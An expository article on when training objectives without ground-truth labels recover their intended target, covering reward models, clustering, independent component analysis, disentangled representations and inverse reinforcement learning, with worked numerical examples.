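# When Objectives Without Ground-Truth Labels Recover Their Intended Target

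## What it means for an objective to recover its target

Engineers train a machine-learning system by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make a measure of error called the loss as low as possible. In the textbook case, every training example has a label giving the right answer. A photograph might be labeled "cat", and the loss rises when the system's output differs from that label. Many systems now learn without such labels because nobody has the right answers or producing them costs too much. Their designers choose something they can measure instead, such as which of two answers a person preferred, or how often a model's answers to the same question agree. They hope the system that does best on this measure is also the one they wanted. Sometimes they can determine mathematically, before training, whether it will be.

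The target is the quantity the designers want the system to learn, such as whether a statement is true or how much people value an answer. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, as clicks stand in for interest. A training objective specifies the loss for the optimiser to minimise. A label-free objective uses no labels of the target, though it may use labels of a proxy.

Most of the systems at issue are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The policy is the system whose behaviour the designers train or select, here usually a language model that responds to prompts. A reward model is a second learned program that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways to use a reward model. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's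 parameters so that high-scoring responses become more frequent, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting policy. Best-of-N draws N responses from the policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy.

Reward models typically learn from comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and training looks for scores that make the recorded picks probable. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B),

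P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The loss is the average of −log P over the choices people made, so it is large when the model gave those choices a low probability. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the procedure as logistic regression on score differences, and the fitted score as a proxy.

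### Objectives with proxy labels and objectives with none

Comparison labels record which answer a person picked. If the target is correctness, a person may still pick the wrong answer because it is longer or more fluent. Observed behaviour has a similar limitation. A driver's route is evidence about what the driver wants, but the driver may have got lost. Objectives that use human judgments or behaviour in this way treat them as labels for a proxy, and their success depends on how the judgments or behaviour relate to the target.

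Other objectives use no labels or human judgments. A program can group examples by similarity, or training can reward a language model for being confident or for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts. Any information about the target must then come from the structure of the data or from what the model learned earlier.

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training rewards, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish rewards that apply human standards through a reusable evaluator, such as a reward model, from rewards that come from a model's confidence, agreement among its samples, stored reference answers, or events in an environment, such as a program passing its tests. A stored correct answer is a label of the target, so an objective that uses one is not label-free, even if the scoring is automatic. They warn that rewards for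 confidence or agreement can reinforce mistakes that a model's outputs share, and that learned scores remain proxies even when they come from human judgments. Removing the human judge therefore changes the source of error but may not reduce the error.

### The population optimum and what it identifies

A population optimum is a solution that minimises the loss given unlimited data and an optimiser that never fails. There may be several. The target is identified if every population optimum gives the same target, and partially identified if the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of candidates but not to one.

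To illustrate the distinction, suppose someone rolls a red die and a blue die and reports only the total. A total of 12 identifies the number on each die. A total of 3 leaves two candidates, red 1 with blue 2 or red 2 with blue 1, and repeating the report would not separate them. The dice are then identified up to a swap, which is enough to determine the higher number but not the number on the red die.

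An invariance is a change, like the swap, that leaves the objective's value the same. Whether it does any harm depends on how the designers intend to use the solution, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact test for this. Let R* be the true reward function, which assigns a value to each step of behaviour. For any reward function R, let f(R) be the data that R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever the designers want to compute from R, such as the best policy. With unlimited data, a reasonable learner ends at some R′ with f(R′) = f(R*), and the data can't distinguish R′ from R*. The ambiguity is harmless for the use g if f(R′) = f(R*) always implies g(R′) = g(R*).

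If all of a reward model's scores rise by 10, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores. Best-of-N doesn't need that level, because responses with scores of 2, 5 and 3 keep their ranking at 12, 15 and 13. But a company that wants to release only answers with a 90% chance of being correct cannot use the scores directly, because a score on an arbitrary scale is not a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) prescribes a separate calibration step for such uses.

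Combining several reward models can go wrong in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model's scores for a prompt are shifted by a different constant. Suppose one model scores two responses 2 and 5, and another scores them 4 and 1. A cautious designer who uses the lower score for each response prefers the first response, by 2 to 1. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores fits its training data equally well, but the designer then prefers the second response, by 5 to 2.

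Identification is also conditional on the assumptions that connect the data to the target. If they hold, the truth is one of the population optima, so optima that agree with each other also agree with the truth. If they are false, the optimum can be unique and wrong. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their theorems, which rest on the assumption that people produce data in the way the learning algorithm expects. Real demonstrations rarely fit that assumption exactly. To recover its target, an objective needs optima that agree, up to changes that are harmless for the intended use, and assumptions that are true or nearly true.

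### Sorting true statements from false ones

Suppose a program places six statements on a line so that similar statements lie close together. Three false statements land at positions 1, 2 and 3, and three true ones at 7, 8 and 9, but the program isn't told which are true. The objective is to split the six into two groups with the smallest loss, which is the sum of the squared distances from each statement to its group's average position. Splitting between 3 and 7 gives averages of 2 and 8 and a loss of 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4. The next best split has a loss of 21.25. The objective therefore has a single best split, which separates the false statements from the true ones.

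The loss does not determine which group contains the true statements. "Right-hand group true" and "left-hand group true" both have a loss of 4, because the loss contains no term for truth. Yet one is correct on all six statements and the other is wrong on all six. A million more unlabelled statements would sharpen the boundary between the groups but would not break the tie. A single label would, because once somebody confirms that the statement at position 8 is true, the labels of the other five follow.

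*Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) splits learning from a few labels into the same two steps, finding the regions from unlabelled data and using labels to assign a class to each region. The number of possible assignments rises from two with two regions to more than three million with ten, but the number of labels needed grows far more slowly. In the easiest case, where the ten classes are equally common and do not overlap, it takes about 29 randomly drawn labelled examples on average to see every region at least once.

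Labels used to name groups are powerful because each one carries information about a whole group. If the groups are 90% pure, one randomly chosen label names them wrongly 10% of the time, a majority of three labels 2.8%, and a majority of five under 1%. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, cite the earlier theoretical result behind this pattern, which is that labelled data become exponentially more valuable than unlabelled data in certain regimes, provided each class is one pure component of a mixture that the unlabelled data identify. They add that one would not expect most realistic data to meet this condition.

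Their doubt matters more for the example than the naming problem. If the six statements had differed mainly in subject, with chemistry on the left and history on the right, the same arithmetic would have found the same two groups with the same loss of 4. Using a single label to name the groups would then classify every chemistry statement as true. More labels could reveal the mistake, but no choice of names could fix it. Dan and colleagues allow for this case, in which the data have identifiable clusters but the true classes do not follow the cluster boundaries.

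Grouping provably works under certain conditions. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) counts a classifier's errors after the most favourable renaming of its classes, because unlabelled data cannot show which name belongs to which class. Its objective favours classifiers that treat neighbouring inputs alike, and it requires every predicted class to have a reasonable share of the data, which rules out putting everything in one class. Every population optimum then has a low error if two assumptions hold. Neighbouring inputs must rarely belong to different classes (separation), and any small part of a class must have enough neighbours in the rest of that class (expansion), so that a boundary through the middle of a class would separate many neighbours. Both assumptions concern how the true classes lie in the data, so unlabelled data alone cannot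 confirm them.

The limit on unlabelled data applies to numerical targets too. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concerns a choice among weak supervisors, imperfect sources of labels from which a student model learns. Let f be the target, and let s and t be the students that two different mixtures of supervisors would produce. The difference between their average squared errors is

‖s‖² − ‖t‖² − 2⟨f, s − t⟩,

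where ‖s‖² is the average squared output of s, and ⟨f, s − t⟩ is the average of the target multiplied by the difference between the students. Anyone with unlimited unlabelled inputs can compute the first two terms. The last contains f, so two targets can be indistinguishable from everything the learner observes and still favour different students. The missing information is limited, though. With m supervisors, the comparisons among all the possible students depend on the target through at most m − 1 numbers, and a designer who could estimate those would not need the rest of f.

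### Three ways to miss

A trained system can miss its target because the population optimum is wrong, because that optimum is not unique, because finite data lead to a different solution from the one unlimited data would give, or because the optimiser stops short of the optimum. *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning* (Liang and Klein, 2008) separated these four errors by experiment. The systems it studied had to discover grammatical structure in newspaper sentences without grammatical labels, and their objective was likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the raw sentences.

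To test whether maximising likelihood itself led to the wrong grammar, they began training from a solution fitted to the correct labels. If the correct grammar had maximised likelihood, the solution would have stayed roughly the same. Instead, likelihood rose and accuracy fell in all three kinds of model they tried. In a phrase such as "the old house", for example, a linguist attaches both "the" and "old" to "house". One of the models could fit such phrases perfectly with a chain in which each word has a single dependent, but not with the linguist's structure, so training moved towards chains. Stopping the optimiser early would therefore have produced a better grammar than letting it finish.

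To study the other two failures, Liang and Klein generated artificial sentences from a known model. This removes the wrong optimum because the true model is now among the solutions available to the learner, although the names of the hidden categories remain arbitrary. For a word-tagging model started from a favourable point, the average difference between learned and true probabilities was between 0.022 and 0.049 with 500 sentences and between 0.002 and 0.004 with 500,000. Runs from a nearly uniform starting point did worse with fewer sentences, but with enough sentences both kinds of run reached about 90% accuracy. For a phrase-structure grammar, one of the three models, a gap of about 10 points remained, which Liang and Klein expected to narrow with more data.

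Limited data and failures of optimisation are real problems, and most identification theorems assume that neither occurs. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) criticises the theory of self-supervised learning, in which a system makes its training signal out of unlabelled data, for assuming infinite data and fully converged training. More data and better optimisers tend to reduce both problems, but they don't correct a wrong optimum and may lead the system to it more reliably. The optimum is therefore the main thing to examine in an objective without ground truth.

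Once the data are given, a set of assumptions determines the optimum, and often nobody wrote those assumptions down when the method was new. Reizinger and colleagues describe one such case, SimCLR, an image-learning method that trains a network to give similar codes to two altered copies of one picture and dissimilar codes to different pictures. Its inventors arrived at it by experiment. Zimmermann and colleagues later proved that its optimum recovers the hidden factors behind the pictures if, among other conditions, those factors are spread evenly over a sphere and the alterations disturb them equally in every direction. Heavy cropping, which SimCLR relies on in practice, does not disturb them equally. The proof did not explain why SimCLR works as well as it does, but it made an unstated assumption explicit, so that people could check it and find it doubtful. For any method that learns without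 ground truth, we can likewise ask which assumption specifies the target in place of labels.

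## How to find out what an objective identifies

To find the assumptions that specify a target, an analyst can start by writing down the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution rather than over a sample. The analyst then finds all its minimisers, looks for the changes that turn one minimiser into another, and checks whether those changes leave the target unchanged.

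Proving that a target is not identified is usually easier than proving that it is, because it takes only one change that alters the target without changing the loss. A proof of identification has to cover every minimiser.

For models fitted by likelihood, the first two steps have a standard answer. Let p be the true distribution of the data x, and let p_θ be the distribution that a model with parameters θ assigns to it. The population loss is the average of −log p_θ(x), which splits into two parts:

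E[−log p_θ(x)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p_θ).

The first part, the entropy of the data, does not depend on θ. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p_θ equals p and positive otherwise. So if any θ reproduces p exactly, the minimisers are all the values of θ that do. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) therefore calls a model identifiable if p_θ = p_θ′ always implies θ = θ′.

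Processing the data cannot remove an ambiguity, because two candidates that produce the same data also produce the same summary of the data. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this for rewards in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but the reasoning applies generally. An analyst who finds an ambiguity in the raw data therefore doesn't need to check each way of compressing the data.

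### Separating two voices

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce a problem that shows the whole procedure at work. Two people speak at once in a room with two microphones. If the voices are s₁ and s₂, the microphones record

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂ and x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂,

or x = As for short. The weights in A depend on where the microphones stand, and the listener knows neither the weights nor the voices. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the voices are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined it as a search for the linear transformation that makes the outputs as independent as possible.

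Some ambiguity is unavoidable. Both recordings stay the same if we double s₁ and halve its weights, flip the signs of s₁ and its weights, or swap the speakers' names. These changes don't matter to a listener who wants to hear each person separately, and setting each voice's variance to 1 fixes the scale by convention.

A rotation does more damage. Suppose both voices have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and define two new signals by turning the pair through an angle θ:

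t₁ = s₁ cos θ − s₂ sin θ and t₂ = s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

Because the voices are independent, their covariance is zero, and so

Var(t₁) = cos²θ + sin²θ = 1,

Var(t₂) = sin²θ + cos²θ = 1,

Cov(t₁, t₂) = sin θ cos θ − sin θ cos θ = 0.

Means, variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so t₁ and t₂ have the same joint distribution as the original voices and are also independent. Applying the reverse rotation to the mixing weights leaves the recordings unchanged. But after a 45-degree rotation, t₁ and t₂ are each an equal blend of the two speakers. The rotation changes the target without changing the loss, so the objective doesn't identify the voices. The same is true for any other shared variance, and unequal variances don't help because the scale of each voice is arbitrary.

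The covariance calculation holds for any two independent sources of equal variance, Gaussian or not, so a method that uses only variances and covariances can't separate them without a further assumption. For non-Gaussian sources, other properties of the distribution do provide evidence. Hyvärinen and Oja take two sources that are uniform between −√3 and √3, whose joint values fill a square. Rotating the sources by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. When t₁ is at its maximum, at a corner of the diamond, t₂ must be 0, so the rotated signals are not independent and the objective rules them out.

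Hyvärinen and Oja find the right angle by looking for the least Gaussian combinations of the recordings, because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than its parts. Kurtosis is one measure of how far a signal is from Gaussian. For a signal y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is E[y⁴] − 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform source. For the rotated signal t₁, it is −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is −1.2 when t₁ is a single source and −0.6 at 45 degrees.

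ICA recovers the sources up to order, sign and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that one Gaussian source is harmless because the rotations that prevent recovery need at least two. This general theorem is usually credited to Comon, though *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes his contribution as rediscovering and popularising such results.

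Other assumptions can replace the non-Gaussian shape. *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (2024) assumes that each source reaches only some of the microphones, so many of the mixing weights are zero. A rotation tends to make zero weights nonzero. Under certain conditions on which weights are zero, covariances alone recover the weights up to order and sign, even for Gaussian sources.

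The theorem also requires at least as many microphones as sources. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the mixing weights when there are more sources than microphones. The weights and the voices are then different targets, because with three voices and two microphones, knowing every weight still leaves two equations for three unknowns at each instant.

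### Curved mixtures

If a microphone distorts loud sounds, its recording is no longer a weighted sum, and x = f(s) for some curved function f. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence does not identify the sources in this case. To see why, suppose we replace each value of x₁ by its percentile, and each value of x₂ by its percentile among the moments when x₁ had the same value. For continuous recordings, the second percentile is uniformly distributed whatever x₁ is, so the two new signals are independent. The replacement is also reversible, so some curved function turns the new signals back into the recordings. The new signals therefore satisfy every requirement for being the sources, but the first is a relabelled copy of the first microphone's recording, with both voices in it.

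*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result about images. Researchers in this field hope to learn a disentangled code, a short list of numbers that each track one factor behind the image, such as an object's position or brightness. By the paper's theorem, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions that leave the factors' joint distribution unchanged but make every output depend on every factor.

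The proof converts each factor to its percentile, and the percentile to the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian. It then rotates the Gaussian values, which does not change their distribution, and reverses the first two conversions. Suppose position and brightness are both uniform between 0 and 1, and compare two images that differ only in position:

| | Position, brightness | Gaussian values | After a 45° rotation | New code |
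|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.50, 0.84 | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0.24, 0.76 |
| Object moved | 0.84, 0.84 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 0.50, 0.92 |

Changing only the position changed both numbers in the new code. A network that undoes the conversions before drawing the picture produces the same images with the same frequencies, so the images provide no evidence for one code over the other. Uniform sources are identifiable in linear ICA because rotation turns their square distribution into a diamond, but here the nonlinear steps before and after the rotation restore the square.

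The theorem covers arbitrary data and unrestricted models. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that it does not account for the structure of real data, which may lead some methods to the right code. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it from them, on seven sets of images. The researchers compared six published penalties for encouraging a disentangled code, at six strengths each, with 50 random seeds for every combination. Because they knew the factors behind the images, they could score how well each model separated those factors.

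On average, the choice of penalty explained 37% of the variance in the scores. The penalty and its strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Measures that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the better models. Labels from another set of images also helped little. Settings chosen with them did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the choice and the test used the same images and score.

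One would expect this if many codes fit the images equally well and chance decides among them. But seeds can also matter because optimisation fails, so the experiment alone would not establish non-identification. The images were simple, and other methods might have done better. Still, a practitioner without labels would have had no good way to tell which of the 12,000 models to keep.

### Using a variable that changes the sources

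An additional observation can rule out the false solutions without labelling the sources. Suppose two independent Gaussian voices each have variance 1 in the first minute of a recording, and variances 4 and 1 in the second. Rotating them by 45 degrees leaves the first minute's distribution unchanged. In the second minute, the rotated signals have covariance (4 − 1) sin 45° cos 45° = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. A listener who knows which minute is which can therefore reject the rotation.

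Not every change helps separate the voices. If the first voice's average rises from 0 to 2 in the second minute and both variances stay at 1, the rotated signals have zero covariance in both minutes, so the extra observation does not rule out the rotation.

Khemakhem and colleagues prove a general version for curved mixtures. They assume an observed auxiliary variable u, such as the time or a class label, and sources that are independent of one another at each value of u. The mixing function must be the same for every value of u and must not map two different settings of the sources to the same observation. If there are n sources, each with a distribution from a standard family with k adjustable parameters, the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u that change the parameters in sufficiently different ways. Two sources that change only in variance therefore require three values. Under some further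 conditions, the population optimum recovers each source up to order and a separate, possibly curved, change of scale. They also prove that Gaussian sources that change only in their averages remain an exception.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to reward models. The auxiliary variable is a nuisance feature, a property such as length that can affect a score but is not part of the target. The method divides the hidden factors behind a response into those that depend on length and those that don't. If length affects the first group strongly enough, the second group is identified as a block, and designers can train a reward model on that block alone. This treats a factor as legitimate only if it is statistically independent of length, so if thorough answers tend to be long, the method may discard thoroughness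 along with length.

Ng and colleagues also consider the case where nobody has measured the nuisance feature. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, and show that the factors common to everyone are identified if people differ enough in the rest. If every labeller favours long answers, length is one of the common factors, and the data are not enough to separate it from what people value.

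### Curvature, bounds and planted targets

Most objectives in use come with no theorem that lists all their minimisers, so analysts need ways to look for ambiguity directly. One is to measure how sharply the loss bends around a solution. The Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives, gives this curvature in every direction. For the two uniform sources, take the loss to be minus the size of the kurtosis of t₁:

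L(θ) = −1.2 + 0.6 sin²(2θ).

At θ = 0 the second derivative of the loss is 4.8, so even a slight rotation raises the loss. For two Gaussian sources, the kurtosis and the second derivative are 0 at every angle, so the loss is invariant to rotation.

With a likelihood loss and a correct model, curvature also indicates how much data is needed to estimate the target along a given direction. After N observations, the standard error along a direction with curvature c is roughly 1/√(Nc). With 10,000 observations, a curvature of 1 gives an error of about 0.01, and a curvature of 0.01 gives an error of about 0.1. A target that is identified in theory can therefore still take a lot of data to estimate accurately.

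The test is local, so the curvature at θ = 0 doesn't reveal that the loss above has another, equally low minimum at θ = 90°, where t₁ is the second speaker. Zero curvature doesn't prove an invariance either, since θ⁴ has a second derivative of 0 at its only minimum. An analyst who finds a flat direction has to follow it and check whether the loss stays constant and whether the target changes. In neural networks the target often doesn't change, because many parameter settings compute the same function.

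When several optima remain, an analyst can compute the lowest and highest values they give the target. For the two Gaussian voices, the correlation between t₁ and the first speaker is cos θ, which runs from −1 to 1, so the bounds rule out no possible value. The combined variance of the voices at the first microphone, a₁₁² + a₁₂², is the same after every rotation, so its bounds coincide and the data identify it.

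Skalse and Abate measure ambiguity by the diameter of the set of candidates that fit the data, meaning the greatest distance between any two of them. In the earlier example of two dice, a total of 7 allows any value from 1 to 6 for the red die, so the diameter is 5, while a total of 12 allows only a 6, so the diameter is 0. The diameter depends on the chosen measure of distance and doesn't show which candidate is true, but a designer can still choose the policy whose worst result across the candidates is best. For a neural network, nobody can search all the optima. Finding two trained models with the same minimal loss and different targets proves that the objective is ambiguous, but failing to find such a pair is only weak evidence that it isn't.

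In a simulation with a planted target, the researcher generates data from a known answer, hides the answer from the learner and compares it with what the learner finds. Khemakhem and colleagues planted five sources in 40 segments of 1,000 observations, mixed them through a neural network and added a little noise. Their method, which used the segment labels, recovered sources whose average correlation with the planted ones was above 0.95. Three VAE methods that did not use the labels failed. Because the planted sources were designed to meet the theorem's assumptions, the result shows that training can reach the optimum the theorem describes, but not whether real sources meet those assumptions.

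Planted targets are particularly good at exposing shortcuts. An earlier method trains a network to tell which segment an observation came from, assuming that the network must learn about the sources to do so. Khemakhem and colleagues made the average of one observed variable differ so much between segments that this variable was enough to tell them apart. The network classified the segments accurately without separating the sources. Its accuracy would have looked like success on real recordings, where the true sources are unknown.

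When a simulation fails, comparing the learner's population loss with that of the planted answer helps to locate the cause. If the learner's loss is higher, the optimiser has stopped short of the minimum. If the losses are equal but the targets differ, the target is not identified. Successes are harder to generalise. The published version of Khemakhem and colleagues' paper claimed that their theorem covered discrete data, but they later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Their simulations still strongly suggest that recovery is possible for discrete data, which justifies looking for the new proof that the claim needs.

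### When the only optimum is wrong

These checks test what follows from a model's assumptions. If the assumptions are false, the model may be unable to reproduce the data, and maximising likelihood then selects the model distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true data distribution. That distribution can be close to the data but far from the target, as Liang and Klein found with grammar. A model can also reproduce the data perfectly and still be wrong, and this error is harder to notice.

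Suppose the two sources are a singer and a guitarist who partly follows her. Let e₁ and e₂ be independent uniform signals with variance 1. The singer produces s₁ = e₁, and the guitarist produces s₂ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2. The recordings are still weighted sums of e₁ and e₂, so ICA recovers those two signals, up to order, sign and scale. This gives the correct signal for the singer, but for the guitarist it gives e₂, the part of the playing that does not follow the singer. The correlation between e₂ and s₂ is only 0.71.

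None of the three tools would detect this. The loss curves upward around the optimum, the optima agree apart from the harmless changes, and a simulation with independent planted sources succeeds. The model would fit more recordings just as well, because the false assumption is about how the players relate to each other, and the microphones never record them separately.

Skalse and Abate define when such an error is tolerable. Suppose the learner assumes that a reward R produces data f(R), when it really produces g(R). The assumption is robust to within ε if R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂). They add conditions, including that f can produce any data that g can, so the learner cannot count on a bad fit to reveal the mistake.

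An analyst can test the effect of a specific violation by introducing it deliberately. If the guitar's correlation with the singer is 0.1, ICA's estimate of the guitar still has a correlation of 0.995 with the real one. This falls to 0.87 if the guitar's correlation with the singer is 0.5. A slight violation of independence therefore has little effect on the estimate in this example. Rewards inferred from behaviour can be much more fragile, because Skalse and Abate find that mild errors in some of the assumptions can produce very large errors in the reward.

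## Rewards inferred from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer what someone wants from how they behave. Given an environment and some observed behaviour, it looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and learns the behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an application, because even a cooperative driver may find it hard to describe her incentives.

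Suppose a taxi driver can look for passengers at a station or at an airport. Her location is the state, and in each state she can either wait or drive to the other place. A transition consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The environment determines the probability of each next state, and in this example the driver always gets where she is going. The reward function R assigns a number to each transition. The total of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. The driver's policy is her rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total from any state.

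Whenever the driver is at the station, she goes to the airport and waits there. She may earn more at the airport, or every transition may be worth 1 to her. In the second case, with γ = 0.5, every policy has a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so every policy is optimal, including hers.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, as Amin and Singh restate the result, a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

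(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a contain the transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the expected discounted reward that the policy earns from each state. The condition therefore compares following the policy with taking action a once and then returning to the policy. If R is zero everywhere, both choices earn zero and any policy satisfies the condition. Further observation cannot rule this reward out, so a learner has to assume that the agent cares about something.

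### Potential shaping

Excluding constant rewards still leaves many candidates. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that designers add to guide training. They proved that optimal policies stay optimal if the new reward has the form

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ gives any number to each state. This is called potential shaping. For the taxi driver, take Φ = 0 at the station and Φ = 4 at the airport. The totals in the table assume that she takes the action once and behaves optimally afterwards.

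| Action | R | Total under R | R′ | Total under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the station | 1 | 2.5 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 2.5 |
| Drive to the airport | 0 | 3 | 0 + 2 − 0 = 2 | 3 |
| Wait at the airport | 3 | 6 | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 2 |
| Drive to the station | 0 | 1.5 | 0 + 0 − 4 = −4 | −2.5 |

Under both rewards, driving is better than waiting by 0.5 at the station, and waiting is better than driving by 4.5 at the airport. Shaping lowers both airport totals by 4 and leaves the station totals unchanged. In general, shaping changes every policy's total from a given starting state by the same amount, because the added terms cancel along any path. The γΦ(s′) that the agent gains on entering a state offsets the discounted Φ(s′) that she loses on leaving it, so only −Φ of the starting state remains.

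The two rewards nevertheless describe different motives. Under R, the driver would rather wait at the airport than at the station, by 3 to 1. Under R′, she values waiting equally in both places, likes the drive to the airport and hates the drive back.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, no other kind of change preserves the optimal policy in every environment. Many more changes can preserve it in a particular environment. Here, for example, raising the reward for waiting at the airport from 3 to 30 leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

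### What different data leave open

Skalse and colleagues also express their test for harmless ambiguity by grouping together the possible rewards that fit a source's data equally well. The source is sufficient for a given use if no group contains rewards that must be told apart for that use. R and R′ produce the same optimal behaviour, so observing that behaviour is not enough to tell them apart. This does not matter for computing the driver's best policy, but it does for finding out whether she prefers waiting at the airport.

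A noisily rational agent's behaviour reveals more about her rewards than an optimal agent's, because how often she makes a mistake depends on how much reward it loses her. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. With β = 1, the driver leaves the station 62% of the time and stays at the airport 99% of the time. Doubling all her rewards would raise the first figure to 73% without changing the optimal policy. R and R′ still give identical frequencies, because the differences in Q between actions are the same under both.

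The table lists the changes to a reward that cannot be detected from each kind of data, assuming unlimited data and a single known environment. A trajectory is a sequence of transitions, and a fragment is a finite piece of one.

| Data | Changes the data cannot detect | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, showing every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
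| Noisily rational behaviour in every state | Potential shaping; moving reward among an action's possible next states without changing its average | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; changes to unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive rescaling and changes to impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always |
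| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the changes listed for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, and positive rescaling | Not always |

Noiseless comparisons can fail to identify the best choice when outcomes are random, because they give only the order of the trajectories' values. Three trajectories worth 0, 1 and 2 have the same order as three worth 0, 1 and 10. But a 30% chance of the best trajectory and a 70% chance of the worst has an expected value of 0.6 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the gamble is better than getting the middle one for certain only in the second case. Noisy comparisons can distinguish the two cases because how often people make mistakes depends on the difference in value, but this works only if their mistakes follow the assumed formula.

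Combining two sources reduces ambiguity about the reward if each can distinguish between some rewards that the other can't. But Skalse and colleagues observe that most sources have similar kinds of ambiguity within a fixed environment.

### Taking the reward to a new environment

One reason to infer a reward instead of copying the behaviour is to predict what the agent would do if circumstances changed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's critique of models fitted to past decisions, which is that people change their decision rules when policies change. Predicting behaviour under new conditions therefore requires knowing the rewards that people actually face.

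Suppose the airport road closes, and a driver who sets out for the airport ends up back at the station. If the learner assigns rewards to actions, R gives 1 for waiting and 0 for setting out, so the driver should wait. R′ gives 1 for waiting and 2 for setting out, so she should keep setting out for an airport she can't reach. Applying the shaping formula to the new transition would correct this, because R′ for setting out would be 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. But the old data include no attempt to reach the airport that ends back at the station, so they don't determine the reward for that transition.

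Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that may depend on the next state. Wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits noisily rational behaviour perfectly in the old environment can have any expected value in the new one. For example, an action that leads to either of two states with equal probability might earn 2 in both, or 10 in the first and −6 in the second. The average is 2 either way, but if the first state becomes 90% likely, the averages are 2 and 8.4.

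### Learning from several environments

Observing the agent under varied conditions removes much of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze who always takes the shortest path to a square x. She may value only x, or she may also value a square y that lies on her way. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, she values y too.

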